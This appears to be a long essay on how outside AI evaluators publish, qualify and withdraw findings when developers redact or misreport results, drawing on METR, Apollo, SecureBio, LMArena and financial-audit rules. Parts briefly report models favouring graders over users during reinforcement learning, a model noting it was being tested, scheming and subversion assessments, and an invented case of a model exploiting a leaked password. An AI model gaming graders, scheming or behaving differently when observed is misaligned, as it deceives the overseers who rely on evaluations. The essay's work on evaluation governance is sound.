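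METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can make limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the content, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The count of 12 successful runs does not fit any of the listed categories, so METR could publish it.

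Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic announced the agreement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Narrow categories can still cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic defended its heavy cuts to METR's October assessment on commercial grounds. In his September essay, Amodei had said a developer could redact commercially sensitive information, along with security-sensitive, privileged and third-party confidential material. Commercial sensitivity is the easiest of these categories to stretch. A developer could argue that the number 12 is commercially sensitive because customers might not buy a model that breaks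 into networks three times in ten. A contract can prevent this by allowing commercial redactions only for information that would help a competitor, not for information that is merely bad news.

Anthropic also gives different evaluators different rights. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and can challenge redactions in public. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, would need Anthropic's permission to publish the 12. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

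Apollo and OpenAI agreed in November 2026 that a team of six from Apollo would work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. Apollo wrote in an announcement quoted by thezvi that OpenAI "may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind our conclusions". The word "request" leaves some doubt about who decides if Apollo disagrees. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, so it could probably publish the figure of 12 or else say that OpenAI had removed a figure that mattered.

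Not all of the other assessors at OpenAI have the same freedom. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found an error in an internal safety document about a model that OpenAI never releases, it could not publish the correct result.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for what Apollo learns from talking to OpenAI's staff. Suppose the 12-in-40 dispute happened under this agreement, and an engineer told Apollo, "We changed those eight scores because the model had found a password you left in the files."

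Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word. It would first try to confirm it independently, perhaps by looking for the password in its own test files and checking the transcripts for signs that the model had used it. If it found the evidence, Apollo could publish the explanation without an attestation, subject to the usual redactions.

If Apollo could not establish the fact, it would ask OpenAI to formally attest that it had changed the scores for this reason. If OpenAI did, Apollo could publish the explanation and tell readers that it was based on OpenAI's statement.

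If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation and had not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions. It might write, "We could not confirm why OpenAI changed eight of our scores, and OpenAI declined to attest to a reason." The terms Apollo announced do not make clear how much of the conversation it could reveal. If Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined to attest to "a matter relevant to scoring," readers would learn far less.

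The rule has some sensible purposes. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and it would be unfair to present a casual remark as the company's position. Staff may also talk more freely if they know that Apollo will not simply publish what they tell it.

Attestation works less well when an employee tells Apollo something the company would rather hide. Suppose the engineer had said instead that a manager ordered the changes to make the model look safer. OpenAI would be unlikely to attest to that, and there might be no document to prove it. Asking for the attestation could also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the order.

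OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi thinks the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk, and reproduces the three researchers' objections to the new terms. All three argued that the structure of the terms makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

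The right to report a declined attestation is still more than METR had in 2025. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the responses. It used a similar checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5, and its public report again left out some of the details and the specific language, according to a comment by METR's Lucas Sato. Readers knew that the developers had given METR assurances, but not exactly what those assurances were.

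### Why developers want redactions

Some information is dangerous to publish. For example, if an evaluator finds a way around the systems that monitor a company's AI agents, a full description would help anyone who wanted to misuse the agents, at least until the company fixed the weakness.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. OpenAI's new assessors can see some of the company's model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a rival could learn a lot from a few careless paragraphs about them. Companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take what they learn to a competitor, Reuters reported. But trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. An evaluator that wants to show how fast AI is speeding up a company's research may need to cite the research methods the company most wants to protect.

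Developers also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a company has shared them with outsiders. A company that expects this may refuse to share them.

Evaluators accept much of this argument and withhold some information themselves. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted level from most of its own staff. SecureBio withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm. Agreeing to redaction rights can also get evaluators more access. For the Frontier Risk Report, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and METR said that the project involved more direct access to non-public information than previous outside evaluations. Without redaction rights,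 the companies would probably have shown METR less.

The usual proposal lets the developer redact but has the evaluator say whether the redactions affect its conclusions. METR did this after its evaluation of GPT-5. Sato listed what METR had removed and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Besides the checklist details, the removed material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI.

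In the invented example, the evaluator might write, "The developer removed one figure from this report, and the removal is material to our conclusion about how often the model succeeds." A reader who had seen 10% in the system card would then have good reason to doubt that number.

The evaluator still has to decide what is material. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and admitted that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without being marked. A redaction can also leave a conclusion intact but make it impossible for anyone else to check, as Anthropic's cuts to the October assessment largely did. Apollo's terms handle this better than a simple yes or no would, because they let Apollo discuss how redactions affect readers as well as its own conclusions.

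### What the voluntary standards require

An evaluator negotiating a contract can point to the standards that evaluators have written for themselves. One is AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and gives examples of how it applies the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

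Several of these examples concern publication. SecureBio controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, but shows them to the developer in advance so that the developer can identify confidential business information. Developers may not redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio indicates whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. None of the examples covers a developer that misstates SecureBio's results in its own system card.

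The Forum has also set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on their findings. These conditions protect the evaluator's own report but, in this summary, do not require the developer to correct a false account of that report elsewhere.

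SecureBio follows some practices that go beyond AEF-1. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes errata when it finds errors in its reports or changes its mind. In the invented example, a separate report would make the 12 public on the day the system card came out, and anyone who read both could see the discrepancy.

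However, SecureBio's principles set no deadline for a developer to correct its card and do not mention objecting publicly if the developer fails to. They also cannot override a contract. SecureBio says it follows them for every model assessment, but in Anthropic's lowest tier it cannot publish without permission. Its current work in that tier is reviewing a risk report, not testing a model, so there may be no direct conflict. If Anthropic used the same terms for a model test, SecureBio could keep a promise to publish independently only if Anthropic agreed.

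Evaluators could fill this gap with a clause that applies only when the developer has cited their work. It might read:

> If the developer publishes a statement about the evaluator's work, the evaluator may publish the results that the statement describes and say whether the statement is accurate. The developer has five working days to request redactions of security-sensitive details, customer data or trade secrets. It may not redact a result for being unfavourable, and it may not use any right of approval or exit to prevent publication under this clause.

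Some developers might avoid the clause by leaving the evaluator out of their system cards. That would probably harm readers less than a false result with an independent organisation's name on it. Developers that want the credibility of an outside test would have to accept that the evaluator can correct the record. In the invented example, the evaluator could send the developer a short statement on Monday and publish "12 successes in 40 runs" the following Monday, leaving out the technique if the developer asked it to.

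## Qualifying a report in public

If its contract allows, an evaluator that cannot get an error corrected can issue a public qualification. This is a statement to readers that a report or finding is wrong, unsupported or incomplete, or that the evaluator could not check it. Because the developer's document stays unchanged, the qualification has to reach the people who read that document and tell them how much of it to discount. It also has to describe the problem accurately, since the developer can easily rebut an exaggerated claim and readers may mistake an understated one for a routine disclaimer.

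### Four forms

The narrowest way to qualify a report is to correct a factual error. In the invented example, the evaluator would write that it recorded 12 successes in 40 runs, not the four reported in the system card. It would take no position on the rest of the card.

An evaluator can also find that the evidence does not support the conclusion. If the developer had reported the 12 correctly but concluded that the model posed no threat to company networks, every figure in the card would be true, and the evaluator would be objecting to the reasoning. METR's complaint about Anthropic's staff survey was mostly about reasoning too. An unsupported conclusion can still be true, as METR thought Anthropic's was, but many readers will take "unsupported" to mean "false", so the evaluator should say whether it has its own view of the conclusion.

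A statement that the scope was too limited is about the evaluator's work, not the developer's. Suppose the evaluator had planned 200 runs on five networks, but the developer gave it time for only 40 runs on one. It could still report that 12 of the 40 runs succeeded, and it would add that it does not know how the model would do on the other four networks.

Sometimes so little of the evidence is usable that the evaluator should give no conclusion. If the evaluator learned after testing that the developer had supplied the wrong model by mistake, its 12 successes would not be evidence about the model in the system card. It should then say that it has no finding, even if it could describe its tests in detail.

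The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the kind of qualification it publishes. To correct a fact or call a conclusion unsupported, it must be able to show that something is wrong with the report. To issue a scope statement or decline to draw a conclusion, it only has to show what it lacked, and the report may be entirely correct. An evaluator is too timid if it has a score for every run but complains only of "limited access", and it is guessing if it calls the developer's figure false without having seen the transcripts.

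### The comparison with financial audits

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer and have standard wording for it. When an auditor cannot simply approve a company's accounts, the international standard ISA 705 requires it to decide whether the accounts are wrong or whether it lacks the evidence to tell. The auditor must also decide whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it spreads through the accounts, affects a substantial part of them, or is fundamental to understanding them.

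| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence and finds the accounts misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A company that overvalues the unsold goods in one warehouse might get a qualified opinion, in which the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the goods. If the company left a large loss-making subsidiary out of its accounts, the auditor would probably give an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts as a whole are wrong. If a fire had destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor might disclaim an opinion.

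Some types of audit opinion have close counterparts in AI evaluation. An evaluator's refusal to give any conclusion closely resembles a disclaimer, and a scope statement resembles an opinion qualified for lack of evidence. A correction of fact resembles an opinion qualified for a misstatement if the error is confined to one part of the report. If an incorrect figure supports the report's main conclusion, the evaluator's finding is closer to an adverse opinion.

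A finding that the evidence does not support a conclusion has no good equivalent in financial auditing. An auditor that finds a company's own evidence weak looks for better evidence, and can approve the accounts if they are right. METR did much the same with Anthropic's report but still criticised the argument. This makes sense because the argument is a large part of a risk report, and readers will want to know whether the developer would have caught a dangerous model with the same reasoning.

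The comparison is also weak because an auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, while an evaluator usually tests one ability or reviews one chapter. An unmodified audit opinion means that the auditor looked for material errors throughout the accounts and was satisfied. Readers can't conclude the same when an evaluator publishes no objection to a system card, because the evaluator may never have read most of the card, or its contract may forbid it to comment.

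Auditors also work from detailed accounting rules, so two auditors who disagree about the value of a warehouse can refer to the same rules. Nobody has written comparably detailed rules for scoring a hacking test or arguing that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. An evaluator that calls a system card "materially misstated" would be claiming an auditor's authority without such rules to support it, so it is better to describe the problem in plain words.

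The largest difference between financial auditors and AI evaluators is in timing and leverage. A company that needs audited accounts must publish the auditor's report with them. If the auditor warns that it will qualify its report, the company often corrects the accounts to avoid this. An AI developer can publish its system card without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator's objection then appears on another website, possibly weeks later, when most of the card's readers have stopped paying attention.

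Evaluators could still adopt some of the requirements in ISA 705. An auditor must state the basis for a modified opinion and, where practicable, quantify a misstatement's effect. If the company restricts the audit after it has begun, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, tell the people who oversee the company. The auditor also may not disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole while approving one part of them under the same accounting rules. Evaluators have no such rule, and some of their statements decline to give an overall opinion but still approve one part.

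### Limits the evaluator puts on its own findings

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often give outside evaluators too little access, information and time, which can make the evaluation less rigorous and its result less certain. Readers learn little from being told that an evaluation was limited unless they also know which way the limit may have pushed the result.

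METR did this when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. It disclosed that it had tested them in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools. It expected more effort to produce better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Readers could therefore treat METR's scores as a likely underestimate of what the models could do. A warning about "limited testing" alone would have left them unsure whether the scores were too high or too low.

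In 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An estimate is robust if it stays about the same when analysts make different but reasonable choices, such as how to score a doubtful run. Reporting a single number for an estimate that is not robust makes the result look more certain than it is.

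The caveat limited METR's own finding and did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting anything. OpenAI had to approve the post, so the case shows that a developer with that right may let a frank caveat through. It is weak evidence that OpenAI would also approve a statement that its own system card was wrong, because such a statement would damage OpenAI much more than a caveat about METR's measurements.

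But if a developer later quotes such a figure in a safety report and omits the warning, the evaluator can point to the caveat it published and request a correction. That request would be much harder to make if the evaluator had never written the caveat down.

Apollo gave a more definite conclusion on the same model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports no evidence of a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". This finding is relative, so if the older models were already risky, GPT-5.6 Sol could be just as risky. A developer that shortened the finding to "Apollo found a low risk of scheming" would misstate it, and Apollo could correct the error without running another test.

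### Apollo gives no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo decided in early 2026 not to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it could not reach even a limited conclusion about the model. It had tested early checkpoints and found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary work. But the model often stated in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo judged that it would need substantial and time-consuming further experiments to learn much. Anthropic reported the decision in the model's system card and told readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

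This is close to an auditor's disclaimer, and Apollo seems to have been right to give it. Saying that it "found no signs of scheming" would have been literally defensible but would have misled most readers. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing a result that didn't help its case.

However, the card's account includes partial reassurance of a kind that an auditor could not add to a disclaimer. A hurried reader may remember that Apollo found no egregious misalignment and forget that Apollo drew no conclusion from this. Omitting the observation would have withheld something true, so it is probably better to put Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion first and its preliminary observations after it.

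Anthropic reported Apollo's decision, and there is no sign that Apollo objected to the wording, so this is not a case of a developer refusing to correct its reporting. It also shows that an evaluator's refusal to conclude can do little by itself, since Anthropic released the model anyway. Unless a developer has promised to wait for an assessment, it can treat a missing one as the absence of bad news.

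### LMArena corrects the impression left by Llama 4

LMArena's dispute with Meta in April 2025 is a good example of a public correction, although it was about a chatbot's performance rather than its safety. LMArena runs a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and it uses the votes to rank the models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena's leaderboard.

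Meta had submitted an experimental model that it had customised for conversation, and the high score belonged to that model rather than the one the public could download. Meta had mentioned this in small print, so it could say that it had not hidden the fact, but most readers would still have assumed that the score belonged to the model being launched.

Within days, LMArena said publicly that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so people could see which answers voters had preferred. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd, and changed its rules for later submissions.

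LMArena had to correct the belief that the original score described the released model. It did not have to withdraw the score, which was a genuine result for the customised model. The new ranking corrected that belief better than a complaint could have, because anyone could see the drop from second place to about 32nd.

LMArena could act quickly because it needed nothing more from Meta. It owned the leaderboard and held the votes, and anyone could download the released model. An evaluator of an unreleased model may need the developer's servers to repeat the test and the developer's permission to publish the transcripts. LMArena's rules could also be read the way Meta read them, which is why LMArena changed them. An evaluator in a dispute should admit this sort of mistake at once, because the developer will mention it.

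### Apollo and OpenAI in December 2026

In early December 2026, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". The evaluation had hardly begun. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that the two sides were still talking. TechCrunch reported the exchange, and other outlets relayed its account.

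The terms of 16 November left plenty to argue about. Apollo was to assess four claims in two stages:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

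According to the text thezvi quotes, OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, along with training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. But the access covered only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI could withhold material if sharing it was technically infeasible, created a security risk or threatened its intellectual property, but not merely because the material was unfavourable. It would also choose which employees Apollo could speak to, although Apollo could suggest names.

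Apollo had expected to need more than this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had said before the December dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

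Chen replied that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The run uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that the "one part" Meinke mentioned was the full training trajectory of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

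Meinke and Chen may be describing the same thing. A reinforcement learning run is one part of a model's training, even if it is the largest run OpenAI has done. The run's size addresses a complaint that OpenAI offered too little data, but not a complaint that the data comes from one place. Roon's description is harder to reconcile with Chen's, because a model's full training normally includes more than one reinforcement learning run. Nobody has published the scope document that would settle the question.

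How much the limit matters depends on the claim. The run is a sensible place to look for incentives to subvert control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI had already found that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. With the transcripts and the rewards, Apollo might be able to tell whether subversion was rewarded during this run, but it could not tell whether the same was true of other runs.

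Apollo could also test checkpoints from the run to see whether it could provoke subversion, and read the model's reasoning to judge how easy subversion would be to detect. Both would again produce findings about one model. The claim about internal use is the hardest to test this way, because training transcripts do not record what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. The monitors that Chen mentioned might help if they cover internal use, but his reported remarks do not make clear whether they do.

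OpenAI can fairly reply that this was only the start. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. The announcement does not confirm that the two stages follow the same division, but if they do, one large training run would be a reasonable subject for the first. Chen's description also matches OpenAI's announcement about METR, whose first assessment would focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But the announced plan for Apollo was broader and referred to models and checkpoints in the plural, so Apollo had some reason to be surprised.

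Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That is plausible for the claim about internal use, but it may be too pessimistic for the claim about training incentives, since Apollo could reach a conclusion about one run and state that it covers only that run.

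Infobae notes in its account of TechCrunch's report that neither side has publicly identified a specific access request that OpenAI refused. OpenAI also did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered inaccurate. Faisal reported that the talks were continuing as of 5 December. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had defended the company's safety record in general terms. METR, Goodfire and Transluce had either declined to comment to TechCrunch or not responded.

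The dispute is about access, not about an error that OpenAI has refused to correct. Apollo has not published any findings from the pilot, so OpenAI has had none to misreport. The closest thing to a disputed statement is the announcement of 16 November. If OpenAI no longer intends to give Apollo several models and checkpoints in the first stage, the announcement has become misleading, and Apollo could ask OpenAI to amend it. None of the accounts mentions such a request.

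The dispute shows that an evaluator can complain publicly during an engagement and get a quick answer from someone senior. Chen's reply gave the public more information about the access than Meinke's short post had. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it called an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, Meinke might have had to wait for the final report.

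### Whether to speak before the talks end

The main reason to speak early is that the evaluator can still change the outcome. A team that accepts a narrow scope and works for four months can publish an honest account of what it could not assess, but by then it is too late to assess it. The public announcement also has effects long before the report does. According to ITPro, OpenAI cited its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Readers were already giving the company credit for an evaluation whose scope had not been settled.

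Private talks also tend to favour the developer, because it can keep things as they are by doing nothing. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that during the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer, according to thezvi. A public promise gives an evaluator more bargaining power if people know the developer is not keeping it.

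Chen made two objections to Meinke's post that need different answers. He called it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". If he is right, Meinke should correct the post, just as a developer should correct an inaccurate system card. Chen also said that OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going", an objection that would apply even if the post were entirely accurate.

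Evaluators have some reason to keep a developer's first offers private, because people negotiate more freely when their tentative offers won't be made public. If evaluators publicise first offers, developers may send fewer engineers and more lawyers to the meetings, and the next evaluator may get a worse deal. An early public statement can also go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had widened the scope a week later, many readers would have remembered only the original complaint.

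But the objection does not justify requiring an evaluator to stay silent until the talks are over, because OpenAI decides whether to grant more access and can keep a request under discussion for as long as it likes. OpenAI had also announced the assessment publicly while part of the arrangement was still open, which weakens its case for asking the evaluator not to describe the access in public. An evaluator can legitimately speak publicly to influence OpenAI's decision if the statement is accurate.

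Meinke was therefore probably right to speak, but his post would have been more useful with some detail. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected a request, delayed it or never received it. OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but the press accounts do not mention whether Apollo had used that procedure first. A statement along these lines, with invented requests, would have been harder to dismiss:

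> Our assessment covers one reinforcement learning run of one model. On 20 November we asked for records of internal use and for checkpoints from two other models. OpenAI has not yet decided whether to provide them. Without the records, we cannot assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. We will update this statement on 11 December.

The statement also answers much of Chen's objection. It describes the talks as unfinished without predicting how they will end, and its date for an update gives OpenAI a chance to improve what the update will report. An evaluator that wants to avoid surprising the developer can send it the statement a day or two before posting.

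A developer can disclose an assessment's limits itself, so that the evaluator does not have to dispute the report in public. OpenAI did this for METR in its November announcement, where a footnote acknowledged that the first assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

### A qualification for 12 in 40

In the invented example the talks are over, and the developer has refused the correction. If the contract contains the clause proposed earlier, the evaluator could post this:

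> **Correction to the reported result of our network intrusion test.** The developer's system card gives our result as 4 successes in 40 runs (10%). We recorded 12 successes in 40 runs (30%), using the scoring rule we agreed with the developer before testing. We did not produce or approve the lower figure, which was still in the card on 22 March. We tested whether the model could break into one small test network without human help. With 40 runs, the true success rate in this test could plausibly be between about 18% and 45%. Our result contradicts the card's conclusion that the model rarely succeeds in this test, but it does not show how often the model would succeed against a real company. We have not assessed the rest of the card.

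The statement leaves out the technique, the transcripts, everything the developer's staff said, and the correspondence about the correction, which may be confidential. It does not accuse the developer of changing the scores to make the model look safer, because the evaluator does not know the motive. The statement's last sentence still gives readers the important fact, which anyone can check by opening the card.

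The middle paragraph prevents the evaluator from making a mistake like the developer's. A headline writer could easily turn "30% of runs on a test network" into "AI can hack three in ten companies". OpenAI itself has argued that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to examine, and that results depend on the harness, the software around the model that controls its tools and helps it recover from mistakes. The evaluator could add a sentence on its harness if the developer has already made those details public.

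Before posting, the evaluator should check the eight disputed runs again. If a password left in the test files explains them, the evaluator should include both rates and that explanation in its statement. If it has lost access to the transcripts and has real doubts about those runs, it should say that it can no longer vouch for either rate.

The statement's title should include the model's name so that people looking for the system card may find it. The evaluator can also send the statement to journalists and researchers who have repeated the 10% figure. If the developer publishes a reply or corrects the card, the evaluator should add a dated note and a link at the top of its own page, because an old complaint about a corrected card would also mislead people.

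Under a stricter contract, the evaluator might have only the right to describe the terms of its work:

> We tested this model under an agreement that does not allow us to publish or comment on our results. The developer wrote the summary of our test in its system card. Readers should not treat that summary as a statement by us.

If the evaluator posts this only when it has found an error, readers will soon learn that it signals one, and the developer could argue that it breaches the contract. The evaluator can reduce that risk by posting the same words after every test under such terms, starting with one where the summary is accurate. Readers could then infer nothing about the 12 from the notice, but they would know that the 10% came from the developer.

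## Withdrawing from the engagement

An evaluator that publishes a correction is still named in the developer's system card, and its staff may still be working on the developer's models. It can withdraw, which means ending the engagement or its consent to have its work cited. It can also retract a published finding, or finish the current job and turn down the next one. People might call any of these "pulling out", but they would have quite different effects in the invented example, where the system card still reports the evaluator's 12 successes in 40 runs as four.

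### Four ways to pull out

| Act | What the public learns | What the evaluator loses | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent to be named or cited | Little, unless the evaluator announces it | Publicity, and perhaps some goodwill | The figure may stay in the card without the evaluator's name |
| Retracting a published finding | That the evaluator no longer stands behind the finding | Some reputation, if the mistake was its own | The developer's figure stays |
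| Ending the current engagement | That the evaluator has left, if either side announces it | The model, the records, contact with staff and any remaining fee | The figure stays |
| Declining future work | Usually nothing | Access to the next model | The figure stays, and the next model may get no outside test |

At most, these acts give readers a reason to doubt the system card and the developer a reason to correct it.

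Withdrawing consent is the most natural response when a developer misdescribes an evaluator's work. But the contract may let the developer summarise the results without asking, and then the evaluator has no consent to withdraw. Even if it does, the developer could delete the evaluator's name and write that "an independent organisation" recorded four successes in 40 runs. Readers would be worse off, because they would no longer know whom to ask about the figure. The contract should therefore cover the result as well as the name:

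> The developer may describe the evaluator's work only in words the evaluator has approved. If the evaluator withdraws approval because the description is inaccurate, the developer will remove the description within two working days and add a dated note saying it has done so.

The right to withdraw is most useful before the release, when the developer must either fix the 10% figure or publish without the outside test. After the release, news stories and saved copies will keep repeating the figure.

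Retracting the finding would be a mistake in this example. The evaluator's count of 12 is correct, and without it readers would have only the developer's count of four. Retraction makes sense when the finding is no longer supported, for example if the evaluator learns that the developer supplied the wrong model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a gentler way to handle findings that go out of date. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For example, the evaluator could publish its 12 successes "for the version we tested in February", and the finding would lapse when the developer replaced that version, without anyone being accused of a mistake. But this would not help with a figure that the developer got wrong from the start.

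The evaluator usually loses the most by ending the engagement. Its duty of confidentiality normally continues, so if it could not publish the 12 before leaving, it still cannot. There may also be little left to withdraw from, because an outside test often finishes before the system card comes out, and the evaluator in the example has probably completed its work already. Leaving matters more in a long embedded assessment such as Apollo's at OpenAI.

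Declining future work is the easiest option, since the evaluator breaks no agreement. It is also the hardest for outsiders to interpret.

### Leaving silently or announcing it

An evaluator that withdraws silently tells only the developer that it is leaving. This keeps the dispute private, so the developer can still correct the card and invite the evaluator back without much embarrassment. It also carries less legal risk than withdrawing publicly.

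The public learns almost nothing from the withdrawal, though. The evaluator's name could be missing from the next system card because the two sides could not agree on dates, or because the evaluator was short of staff. For example, AI Lab Watch noticed a gap in METR's access after early 2023, but the gap does not show who ended the arrangement or why.

An announcement can be very short. In the invented example, it might read:

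> We have ended our work with this developer and no longer consent to its use of our name or results. Readers should not rely on the summary of our network intrusion test in the developer's system card. We recorded a different result in the same 40 runs, but our agreement does not allow us to publish it.

The second and third sentences could breach a strict confidentiality clause. The first is the safest because the developer has already made the engagement public by citing it. An evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty if, before testing, it negotiates the right to announce its departure and give a general reason, such as "a disagreement about how the developer reported our results".

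None of the best-known recent disputes is a documented case of an evaluator withdrawing over a developer's reporting. After disagreeing with Anthropic's February risk report, METR went on to review two sections of the August one. LMArena tested a second version of Llama 4, and Apollo was still negotiating with OpenAI in early December. Apollo's decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest, but the reason was that its evidence was weak. Financial auditing is therefore a better place to see how a withdrawal can work.

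### What happens when a financial auditor pulls out

A financial auditor can withdraw a report it has already issued, or it can resign. Rules in the US and the UK make it hard to do either unnoticed.

In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 2905* covers an audit report that turns out to be unreliable. The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets standards for the auditors of public companies. Suppose an auditor approved a company's accounts in March and hears in June that the company's main warehouse was already empty in January. The auditor then has to:

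1. Establish whether the information is reliable and was already true when it signed its report, and ask the company to help.
2. Advise the company to disclose the fact, if it would have changed the report and people who would care about it are still relying on the accounts. The company would normally issue corrected accounts. If a long investigation is necessary first, it should tell known users not to rely on the old ones in the meantime.
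3. Check that the company has made the disclosure.
4. If the company refuses, tell every director about the refusal and about what the auditor will do next.
5. Tell the company that it must no longer associate the audit report with the accounts, and warn regulators and anyone the auditor knows to be relying on the report.

The auditor takes the last step unless its lawyer recommends otherwise. Its statements to outsiders should be precise and factual, without comment on anyone's conduct or motives.

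If the company will not cooperate, the auditor may be unable to finish its investigation. The auditor can then say that it has received information that the company has not helped it check, and that nobody should rely on its report if the information is true. It may do this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading. An AI evaluator could use almost the same wording if it suspected it had tested the wrong model and the developer refused to confirm the version.

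A company cannot avoid the procedure by dismissing the auditor. The PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretation 22* (AI 22) requires the auditor to investigate new information of this kind even after leaving the engagement.

The procedure is still current. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which covers auditors who discover faults in their own completed work, refers to it in a revision that takes effect on 15 December 2026. The revised standard also treats an audit report in a company's latest filing as evidence that people are relying on it, unless reliance would be impossible or unreasonable. Evaluators could sensibly assume the same about a system card that is still online.

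AS 2905 deals with an auditor's own report, so it does not match the invented example exactly. In the example, the evaluator's result is sound but the developer has misquoted it. The evaluator would need only the part of the fifth step in which the auditor separates its work from the client's document and warns readers.

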